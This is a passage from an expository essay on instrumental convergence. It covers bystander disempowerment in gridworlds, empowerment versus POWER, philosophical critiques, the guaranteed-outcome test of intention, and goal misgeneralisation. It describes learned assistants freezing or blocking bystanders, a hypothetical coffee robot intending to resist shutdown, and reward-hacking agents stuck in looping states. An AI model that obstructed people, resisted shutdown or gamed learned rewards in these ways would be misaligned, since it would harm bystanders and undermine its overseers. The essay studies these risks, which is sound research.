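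Foresight was enough to remove the opposition in the single-step gridworld calculation, but it is not enough in the landmark room, where the scarce resource is the partner itself. Each agent needs the other's help, and knowing where the other wants to go does not provide it.

The experiment measured how well the agents learned to work together and did not test whether they would obstruct each other. The agents had no beam and little reason to get in each other's way. Independent goals led to neglect here, a milder problem than the shooting in Gathering.

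The agents could largely solve this problem by communicating. In a procedure called the Goal-coordination game, one agent draws a goal and sends a message, and the other receives the message before choosing its own goal. The messages mean nothing at first. Each agent records how much reward has followed each combination of goal and message, and favours the combinations that have earned more. Pairs trained this way reached a test reward of 0.914, although each agent was still maximising only its own reward.

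The agents did not always choose the same goal. In one version, where two-landmark goals gave four times the reward of single-landmark goals, the first agent sometimes chose a single landmark and the second chose a pair that included it. The second agent could then earn the larger reward by relying on the first to cover the shared landmark. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to buying pasta sauce after a housemate has promised to buy the pasta.

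## An assistant trained for one user that takes options from a bystander

Every agent in the apple games and the landmark room collected rewards for itself, but an AI assistant works for somebody else, often in a place other people also use. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant keeps the manager's week flexible by reserving the few available meeting rooms. Colleagues find it harder to arrange their own meetings, although the assistant's objective has nothing to do with them.

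Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and study the problem on small grids. (The paper is the 2026 revision of *When Empowerment Disempowers*, with a theorem and further experiments.) The *user* and the *bystander* are simulated people who each walk to their own goal positions. Only the *assistant* learns, and its reward depends on the user alone.

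In the main case, the assistant knows neither person's goal and tries to increase the user's influence over what happens next. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed this objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* because it is hard to work out what a person wants, and an assistant that acts on a wrong guess can do harm.

### Actions that stop making a difference

*Effective empowerment* measures how much an agent's choices matter. It is the mutual information between the actions that agent i takes over the next n steps and the state of the world after those steps:

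Empᵢ(s) = I( i's next n actions ; state after n steps | present state s )

Mutual information is the average amount an observer of one thing can learn about another (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

For example, suppose a bystander at a crossing chooses one of four moves with equal probability. The table shows the bystander's effective empowerment over a single step for different actions by the assistant.

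| What the assistant does | Where the four moves lead | Bystander's effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps out of the way | Four different places | 2 bits |
| Blocks one path | Two moves lead to the same place | 1.5 bits |
| Blocks two paths | Three moves lead to the same place | 0.81 bits |
| Blocks every path | All four moves lead to the same place | 0 bits |
| Carries the bystander to a random place | Any of the four places, whatever the move | 0 bits |

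If an assistant carries the bystander around, the bystander can still end up in any of the four places but no longer controls which one. Yang and colleagues chose empowerment partly because a measure that only counted reachable states would show no loss in this case.

Effective empowerment is calculated for one particular way of choosing actions, while full empowerment uses whichever way would give the most information. The difference can be large. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. The agent has two real options, so its full empowerment is 1 bit. If it chooses among the 100 actions with equal probability, its effective empowerment is only about 0.08 bits, because it almost never picks the action with the different effect.

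An assistant's behaviour also affects which states the bystander gets into later. Yang and colleagues therefore add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, discounting later steps as usual:

J_B(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · Emp_B(s_t) ]

Here π is the assistant's policy. *Bystander disempowerment* is the drop in this total when a learned assistant, with policy π_A, replaces a reference assistant, with policy π_ref:

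D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

If D_B is above zero, the learned assistant disempowers the bystander relative to a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. The environment and the two people's policies are the same in both cases, so only the assistant can account for the difference.

### The tradeoff theorem

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They start from what they call a *local tradeoff action*, which is an action by the assistant that, compared with the reference assistant, raises the user's expected future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both are positive.

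The theorem also needs a measure of how much more often the learned assistant takes such actions:

η = Σ d(s) · max(0, π_A(tradeoff actions | s) − π_ref(tradeoff actions | s))

The sum runs over all states, and d(s) is the discounted number of steps that the learned assistant spends in state s. Finally, ε_out is an upper limit on everything the bystander gains outside these actions. The theorem is that

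if η · δ_B > ε_out, then J_B(π_A) < J_B(π_ref)

In the proof, the bystander loses at least δ_B from each extra tradeoff action, and so at least η · δ_B from all of them together. All other changes help the bystander by at most ε_out, so the bystander is worse off overall if η · δ_B > ε_out. For instance, with η = 4, δ_B = 0.5 bits and ε_out = 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits and gains at most 1.5.

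The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. If the bystander's losses outweigh all its gains, it loses overall, and the theorem gives no independent way to find ε_out. The losses are also less local than their name suggests, because an action's value includes everything that happens afterwards. In the first state of an episode, the bystander's average loss over the learned assistant's actions is by definition D_B, the quantity in question.

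The proof never uses the user's gain, δ_U, so it would also work for an assistant that obstructed the bystander and did nothing for the user. The theorem therefore doesn't show that helping one person tends to harm another, or how often the two go together. It does give a useful description of cases where they do, and Yang and colleagues point to bottlenecks that the assistant can control, such as a hallway wide enough for one person, as a typical example. Evidence that assistants learn to make such tradeoffs has to come from experiments.

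### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Disempower-Grid is a set of small grid environments with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander cannot walk through boxes. Each receives a reward of 1 for reaching its own goal position, and a new goal then appears somewhere else at random. As with the apple agents, neither person's reward depends on the other's, but unlike those agents, the user and the bystander do not compete for rewards.

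Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do. An assistant with a body walks around the grid and moves boxes that are next to it. One without a body can move any box to a neighbouring open cell. In a third setting, the assistant without a body can also freeze the bystander in place for a while.

They also compared two objectives for the assistant. The first is to maximise the user's effective empowerment. The second, called goal inference, is to maximise the likelihood that the user reaches its goal, which this assistant can observe. The assistants learned with PPO, in episodes of 50 steps.

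Bystanders lost empowerment in 27–96% of the generated environments, depending on the assistant. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate was 56% for assistants with a body and 31% for those without one. Under goal inference, the rates were much closer, at 61% and 58%.

The assistant that could freeze the bystander had both the lowest and the highest rate, with 27% under empowerment maximisation and 96% under goal inference. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a range of 27–56% for the empowerment-maximising assistant. At least in this setting, an assistant that knew where the user was going was therefore more dangerous to the bystander than one that only tried to keep the user's options open.

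These percentages count environments, so they do not measure how much influence the bystander lost. Yang and colleagues also do not say how large a drop must be to count. They estimate empowerment from random simulations, so if any drop counted, an assistant with no real effect would appear to disempower the bystander in about half of all environments. The 96% rate is well above that, but 56% and 61% are not far from it. Rates of 27% and 31% suggest that the bystander usually kept its influence or gained some.

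### How the bystander lost influence

In one of the few layouts that the first version of the paper examined in detail, boxes trapped the user in a corner at the start, and the bystander had to leave through a hallway. The assistant pushed a box to the right, which freed the user but closed the hallway. It could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did. The assistant would have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box.

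Closing the hallway was therefore a side effect. It did not help the user, so it was not an instrumental goal even in the weakest sense of being useful. The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but it also had no reason to prefer a harmless alternative that was equally good for the user.

An assistant with a body can also block the way itself. When the researchers allowed assistants to push boxes but not pull them, the assistants helped the user less. They still disempowered the bystander about as much, partly because they could not undo their mistakes.

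Freezing is different because it acts directly on the bystander. In a layout the researchers designed by hand, an assistant trained only to increase the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues report that the user's empowerment and the bystander's losses both rose as the assistant froze the bystander more. All three could have risen simply because the assistant was learning, so this does not prove that freezing helped the user.

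There is a plausible reason why it would help, though. If the bystander sometimes gets in the user's way, the user's moves have less predictable results. A frozen bystander causes fewer surprises, which increases the mutual information between what the user does and where the user ends up. In that case an empowerment-maximising assistant would have an instrumental reason to keep other people still, much as a Gathering agent has a reason to remove its rival. (The single layout does not conflict with the rate of 27%, which covers many generated ones.)

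Greater capability can also reduce the harm. An assistant without a body never blocks a hallway by standing in it. It also has more choice about which box to move and where, so it can often free the user without putting a box in the bystander's path. This would explain why the rate fell from 56% to 31% under empowerment maximisation. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user while doing less accidental harm. The goal-inference results show that capability alone doesn't have this effect.

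The layout also matters. In a separate test, the researchers kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of one layout but moved the goals and a key that each person had to collect first. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. The result hardly depended on where the two people wanted to go, so the conflict came from the hallway and what the assistant could do to it.

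### What the results depend on

The program that generates the environments looks for a starting position where the user has few ways out, then places boxes next to the user. It keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to its goal. The user therefore starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. This is a reasonable way to find disempowerment, but it probably makes the rates higher than they would be if the same placement rules applied to both people.

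Whether the learned assistant counts as disempowering the bystander can depend on the reference assistant. Suppose the bystander's total empowerment is 60 bits with an assistant that does nothing, 50 bits with one that moves at random, and 55 bits with the learned assistant. The learned assistant then leaves the bystander with 5 bits less than the assistant that does nothing, but 5 bits more than the random one. The random assistant may reduce the bystander's empowerment by accidentally pushing boxes into the bystander's path.

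The researchers' estimate of empowerment also differs from their formal definition, in which everyone follows their own policy. Their program fixes an agent's first action, has everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and records where the agent ends up. It repeats this many times for each possible first action, then calculates how much information the first action gives about the final position.

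It makes sense for the two people to move randomly, because a bystander that always takes the shortest route to its goal is so predictable that its actions carry very little information, and an assistant would have almost no empowerment to take away. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that someone who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no information through their actions.

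This assumption makes less sense for the assistant, because it ignores what the assistant would really do next. A box stays where the assistant pushed it, so the estimate includes the box's effect. But if the assistant itself is blocking a hallway, it soon wanders off in the simulation, so the estimate counts the obstruction as brief even when the assistant would really stay there. Agent H in the gridworld maze learned its policy under the same false assumption.

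Only the assistant learns in these experiments. The user and bystander follow fixed path-planning policies, so they can walk around an obstacle but cannot learn to expect one. Real people would adapt, perhaps by avoiding the hallway when the assistant was near or by complaining to its owner. Yang and colleagues accept this limitation and say they wanted to establish the effect in the simplest case first. The experiments do not show whether adapting would restore most of the bystander's influence or only change how the bystander lost it.

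### Empowerment and POWER compared

Effective empowerment and POWER are both meant to measure what an agent could do when its goal is unknown. POWER averages over many possible goals, while empowerment measures only influence, without reference to goals.

This can make empowerment a poor guide to what matters to people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has three steps to enter one of four rooms, and a panel of seven switches that nobody cares about. One assistant unlocks the rooms but disables the switches, and another enables the switches but locks the rooms. With the switches enabled, the person can flip any of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of full empowerment. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps or never enter one, which gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits,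 so an assistant that maximised empowerment would lock the rooms.

POWER gives the opposite answer if the only possible goals are to enter rooms. If it instead averages over independent random rewards for every state, as in the gridworld experiments, the positions of the switches also count, and POWER could favour the panel too. POWER's advantage is that a researcher can choose which goals to include.

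Myers and colleagues prove a connection between the two approaches. They assume that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that the person tends to choose actions that serve the goal. For a long enough horizon, the square root of the person's empowerment is then at most a constant times the person's average reward over those goals, a quantity close to POWER. High empowerment therefore guarantees some average reward. The example of the panel of switches doesn't contradict this, because the people in it have no goals involving the switches, so their goals are not spread evenly.

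The measures also give different results for the three-by-three board, where H had less POWER when A had more freedom to move. The estimate used in Disempower-Grid would show no change over a single step. From the centre, H's five moves would still lead to five different cells wherever A stood, so its effective empowerment would stay at log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

In the maze, however, both measures would fall when a box closed the end of the corridor and left H with two cells to move between. Disempower-Grid therefore gives evidence about obstruction, where one agent physically limits what another can do.

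## Testing whether a trained agent pursues an instrumental goal

POWER and empowerment measure how much a situation would help an agent, but not whether the agent will try to bring it about. Several critics of instrumental convergence have focused on this difference.

### Useful things that an agent may not pursue

A billion dollars would help most people with whatever they want to do, yet few people set out to become billionaires. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses this example to distinguish what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Getting rich takes time that a person may value more than the money, and the attempt may fail. When people say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, they may mean either that resources would be useful to it or that pursuing them would be rational. Only the second claim is about what the system will do, and it is harder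 to establish.

Thorstad makes the same distinction between *goal realisation*, the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals, and *goal pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Agents usually have several goals, and one goal can stop an agent from doing what would help achieve another. Thorstad cares about other people and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AI agents would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity.

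Some people reply to Gallow that the costs of acquiring resources would be negligible for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer when we know nothing about the agent, but it is weaker in the apple game Gathering, where we know the reward and the cost of tagging a rival is the number of apples the agent could have picked in the meantime.

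Gallow also finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. A bias here means only that the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular option out of n. Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival or resources. Tarsney replies that the exact probability matters less when the stakes are this high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

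The bias against chance could matter a good deal when two agents share an environment, although Gallow studies a single decision-maker. An agent that cannot predict its neighbour leaves more to chance whenever the neighbour is free to move. It may therefore have a reason to confine the neighbour, even if they never compete for anything.

### What counting goals can and cannot predict

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues count how many rearrangements of an agent's rewards favour each option. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of the same numbers would favour staying on.

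The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts that it could, and compares the agent to someone who helps an old woman across the street instead of robbing her. That person did not avoid crime by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options would mean that most rearrangements of their values favour some crime, but it would not make the person more likely to commit one.

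A count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland much the same, in which case counting states was a mistake. POWER has the same weakness, since splitting one cell of a gridworld into ten, each with its own random reward, would raise the POWER of every cell nearby.

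The best reply is that counting goals makes sense where training leaves a goal undetermined. A normal upbringing covers helping and robbing, so it leaves no undetermined goals to count there. Krakovna and Kramar instead consider states the agent never encountered in training, and they count only the goals that fit its training. Turner and Tadepalli add that an agent need not be optimal for this kind of result to hold. Even so, Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that an agent could easily have ended up with any of the remaining goals.

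### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney accepts that power is useful for most goals but proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which option in each pair an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

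| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average for independent values drawn evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. The last row, which is not in Tarsney's paper, uses the same kind of random values as the gridworld experiments. With those values the two options are exactly equal, although many agents would clearly prefer one. POWER can rank all the cells of a board only because the researchers chose a particular distribution of rewards.

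A ranking is still possible in some cases. If one option widens the range of things an agent can bring about in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it. This partly answers Gallow's point about what an agent must give up, though it doesn't establish how much the agent would give up. In the extreme case, near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, would tempt most such agents. Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to be much less predictive in a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky.

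More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another friend suggested. So each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, more power for one means less for the others. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others.

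### Reward as a poor guide to goals

Turner later came to doubt the approach behind the theorems. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the theorems, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". A similar warning now appears above Stavrianos's post on POWER in games. Turner argues that a reward function does not describe what the trained agent wants. Reward acts much like a setting that controls how strongly each experience changes the network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something other than reward.

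The warning barely affects the gridworld experiments, because their agents do not learn by trial and error. Turner also notes that the later work with Tadepalli treats reward more realistically. But for agents that do learn, such as those in Gathering, the warning is hard to answer with more theory. We need a way to find out what these agents are pursuing without inferring it from their reward.

### The guaranteed-outcome test

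Suppose Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases a definition of intention on this observation. In its simplest form, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

The definition separates intended effects from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it, because he would still have lit the fire for the money if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

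Intention also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee may have to find beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If nobody could switch it off, it could skip the resistance and still bring the coffee. The robot therefore intends to resist, but only as a means of bringing the coffee.

This first version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these reasons would be enough by itself. If only the tax saving were guaranteed, keeping the money would still not be as good as giving it, so the first version wrongly implies that she does not intend the saving. In the second version, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good, and no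 smaller set would do. Alice's three benefits form such a set. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is not in the set because the three benefits are enough without it.

The requirement that no smaller set will do also rules out an intention to close the hallway in Disempower-Grid. The assistant freed its user by pushing a box that shut the bystander in, but stepping aside would have freed the user just as well. Since stepping aside was just as good without any guarantee that the hallway would close, the smallest set is empty, and the assistant did not intend to close the hallway. On a literal reading of the first version, which lacks this requirement, closing the hallway might count as intended, because stepping aside would also be just as good if the hallway were guaranteed to close.

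The third and final version of the definition excludes outcomes that the agent wanted but got by luck. In the example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. Sometimes the signal does not get through, and a submarine happens to choose the minefield anyway. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it on that occasion, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. This version therefore applies to particular circumstances as well as particular outcomes, and again includes no more of them than necessary.

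Ward and colleagues write the central condition as an inequality. If π is the agent's policy, π̂ is an alternative it could have followed, and Y is the set of outcomes to guarantee, then

E[ utility under π ] ≤ E[ utility under π̂, with Y as it would have been under π ]

Y must be as small as possible, and so must the set of circumstances in which each of its outcomes is guaranteed.

### From causal diagrams to behaviour

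One can rule out many intentions simply by drawing what causes what. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility:

decision → outcome → utility

Bob's fire leads to the insurance payment, which leads to something he values. The fire also destroys Alice's car, but no arrow leads from that to anything Bob values. In Gathering, firing leads to the rival's absence, which leads to more apples.

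A path shows only that an intention is possible. Ward and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome, but with other numbers it may not. The diagram for Gathering has the same arrows whether apples are scarce or plentiful, but tagging is worthwhile only when they are scarce.

The same path is the condition for an *instrumental control incentive*, which Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2021. An agent has this incentive if it would matter to the agent whether it could influence an outcome separately from everything else its decision affects. This is closer to asking whether control of the outcome would be useful, whereas intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

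Applying the inequality directly requires knowing the agent's utilities and its beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only behaviour. The researcher fixes an outcome so that it will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy after an outcome is fixed, and switches policy only when it gains by switching.

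Ward and colleagues apply this version to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Di Langosco and others found that an agent trained on the standard game kept running to the right-hand end after the coin was moved elsewhere. It did so even when the coin was directly in front of it at the start, so Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, no longer ran to the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, which suggests that it had been running there for the coin.

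The evidence about the second agent is a little less direct than it looks, because moving a coin changes what the agent sees as well as how easily it can get the coin. A network that had only learned to go towards anything that looks like a coin would behave the same way. Most people would say that such a network pursues coins, but the result does not show that the agent represents coins as a goal and plans how to get them.

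### Where the test can mislead

A change that is supposed to guarantee one outcome can also affect something else. In an example from Ward and colleagues, the 2023 language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user's message also said that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once this outcome was guaranteed.

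Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have already known, and the explicit mention changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The test assumes that the researcher and the agent agree on what causes what, which is hard to check with a language model.

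The behavioural version also assumes that the agent adapts well to changes. A system that never adapts will appear to have no intentions, and one that changes its behaviour for an irrelevant reason will appear to have intentions it lacks. Researchers can also rarely test every combination of outcomes that might together have been the agent's reason for acting.

Finally, the definition covers one agent making one decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. In a game between two learners, guaranteeing an outcome may change the behaviour of both. If agent 1 stops shooting, this may be because agent 2 has started to keep its distance. The simplest way to apply the test is to hold the other agent's policy fixed, as in the gridworld experiment, where H's policy stayed fixed while A was trained.

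### Frozen policies and retrained ones

If an agent fails to adapt to a change, the tester has to check whether it had a chance to learn about the change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares of ice. The mouse can go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

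The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that gets many more attempts will learn to go left, but even a mouse that only wants cheese will keep going right if it cannot learn about the move.

Once training ends and a network's weights are frozen, most policies cannot adapt to a change in what their actions do. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the policy together with the process that trained it is an agent, but the policy alone generally is not. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

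Retraining an agent under new conditions shows what the training process responds to, while testing a frozen policy shows what that network does. The results can differ, so researchers should state which one they are testing.

Kenton and colleagues also provide a way to tell whether an agent values something for its own sake, which the guaranteed-outcome test can't do. Alice would stop watering her plants if their growth were guaranteed, whether she loves plants or grows them to sell. We can find out which by cutting the link between the plants and whatever they lead to, for example by closing the market. Similarly, if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, it would stop mattering to the mouse how slippery the ice was. This shows that the mouse's position was only a means to the cheese.

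### A test for Gathering

These ideas suggest an experiment to find out why agents in Gathering shoot each other. The design below is not from a published study. It compares three explanations:

- Removing the rival is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it leads to more apples.
- Removing the rival is a side effect. Firing costs almost nothing when there is no apple within reach, so an agent with nothing better to do may fire at random and sometimes hit.
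- Tagging began as a means but has become a habit that the agent values in itself, and it will tag whenever it can.

The second explanation, that idle agents fire at random, also predicts more firing when apples are scarce, which is what Leibo and colleagues found. But they also found that agents fired more when tagged rivals stayed away for longer, which random firing would not obviously explain.

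The experiment would use three modified versions of the game. In the first, the rival goes away for the usual time whatever the agent does. In the second, apples are so plentiful that the rival's absence makes no difference. In the third, the beam has no effect. The table shows how many apples an agent would collect over 35 steps, using the same rough assumptions as the earlier break-even calculation. Tagging takes ten steps, during which the agent picks nothing, and the rival is then away for 25 steps. Apples grow back at 0.5 per step, or 1 per step when plentiful.

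| Version of the game | Apples if the agent tags | Apples if it only picks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| Rival leaves for free after ten steps | 12.5 | 15 |
| Apples are plentiful | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Beam has no effect | 6.25 | 8.75 |

The first two rows satisfy the inequality from Ward and colleagues. An agent that tags in the normal game collects 12.5 apples. If it picked apples instead, it would collect 15 with its rival's absence guaranteed but only 8.75 without the guarantee, so the inequality holds only with the guarantee. An agent that chose to tag because of these figures would have intended to remove its rival.

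The experiment has to find out whether a real network learned to tag for some other reason. The next table shows what should happen to the rate of firing while the rival is in play, if the agent has had the chance to learn what has changed. The last row covers a further possibility, that the agent has come to value the rival's absence for its own sake.

| Explanation | Rival leaves for free | Apples are plentiful | Beam has no effect |
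|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Side effect of idle firing | No change | Falls | No change |
| Tagging is an end in itself | No change | No change | No change |
| The rival's absence is an end in itself | Falls | No change | Falls |

Making apples plentiful and letting the rival leave without being tagged would together distinguish all four explanations, but no single change would. Making apples plentiful would reduce both deliberate tagging and idle firing, because agents would have apples to pick. Letting the rival leave would not show whether the agent wants the rival gone for the sake of apples. Disabling the beam serves as a check, because it should always give the same result as letting the rival leave. If the results differed, one of the changes would probably have affected something it was not meant to, as in the C-4 example.

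### Running the test on a frozen network

A researcher who simply disabled the beam for a network already trained in Gathering would learn very little about why it fires. The rival would look the same as it did in training, so the network would fire as before. It would also fire as before if the rival were about to leave without being shot, because it would see no sign of this. Of the three changes, the network could see only the extra apples. The results would therefore suggest that it fires idly or as an end in itself, even if it had learned to fire only because doing so led to more apples.

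Training new agents from scratch in each version avoids this problem. If they rarely shoot when the rival leaves without being shot, then training normally produces shooting because shooting removes the rival. But retraining cannot show whether the original agent had come to value shooting as an end in itself, because a new agent that never gained anything from shooting had no opportunity to come to value it that way.

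As a compromise, a researcher could teach an agent what a signal means without teaching it how to respond. In some training episodes, rivals would carry a blue mark and always leave on their own after ten steps, and the agent would be unable to fire its beam. In other episodes, rivals would have no mark and the beam would work. The researcher would then freeze the agent's network and, for the first time, give the agent a working beam in an episode with a blue-marked rival.

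If the agent shot unmarked rivals but spared blue ones, with the same number of apples in view, this would be good evidence that it shoots rivals to get rid of them. But it might spare blue rivals just because it is reluctant to fire at anything unfamiliar, so the training should also include rivals with a meaningless red mark, again in episodes without a beam. If the agent shot red rivals but not blue ones, this would be hard to explain unless it shoots to get rid of rivals. If it shot both, the result would be unclear, because it might have failed to combine two things it had learned separately.

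Even a clear success would not prove that the agent plans. A Q-network could learn from experience that picking apples near a blue rival leads to a better harvest than usual, and that might be enough for it to assign a higher value to picking than to firing.

To test the effect of plentiful apples, the researcher should train agents with many different supplies of apples, then test them with more than they have ever seen. An agent trained only with scarce apples may keep shooting rivals when apples are plentiful, because "shoot rivals" and "shoot rivals when apples are scarce" would have produced the same behavior in training. The CoinRun agents also differed in how varied their training was.

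### How a means becomes an end

The agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for shows *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The guaranteed-outcome test could show whether this has happened. If every box were certain to open without a key, an agent that collected keys only to open the boxes would stop, while one that had come to value the keys themselves would continue.

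Thorstad describes a similar case in which an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them as fast as possible, and in new environments it destroyed the forest. Harvest agents may offer a more social example. They first tagged each other when apples were very scarce, and later also when apples were more abundant. They may have discovered that removing a rival early helps, or tagging may have spread beyond the situations where it was useful. The experiment above could distinguish between these explanations.

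Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will persist in more capable systems. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the boxes is pointless, and GPT-4o rejected the strategy as counterproductive when Thorstad described it. The doubt is reasonable, since the key agent and the tree agent were very simple systems with narrow training. But GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, because a model that can identify the mistake when someone describes it might still make a similar one during a long task in which nobody points it out.

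A fault in the reward can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that learns what Alice wants by watching her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If her reason is health, an assistant that cannot tell the difference may serve her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

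A common training method has the same weakness. People compare short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider what a clip is likely to lead to, the learned reward will include some of the *value* of each state as well as its true reward, so it will reward the agent for getting into a promising position.

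Marklund and colleagues show that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In their three-state example, a waiting state gives no reward, a stepping stone gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. The agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

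Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to reach the goal waits for 100 steps on average, then spends one step on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone +5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the full journey is worth only about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone is worth 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there permanently, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible result. Even a learned reward of 1 for the stepping stone, a hundredth of the goal's reward, would cause this.

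The example works only because the agent can rarely reach the goal but can return to the promising state, or stay in it, without limit. Both conditions also held in an earlier experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, which Marklund and colleagues cite. In that game, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. When trained on a reward function learned from human feedback, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

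Gathering could meet the same conditions if its reward came from human judgements. People comparing short clips might well prefer those that end with the rival out of play, because they expect the agent to collect more apples afterwards. A reward function learned from their choices would reward the agent for the rival's absence. The agent can only collect apples as fast as they grow back, but it can tag the rival every time the rival returns, so it might spend the whole game tagging and pick hardly any apples.

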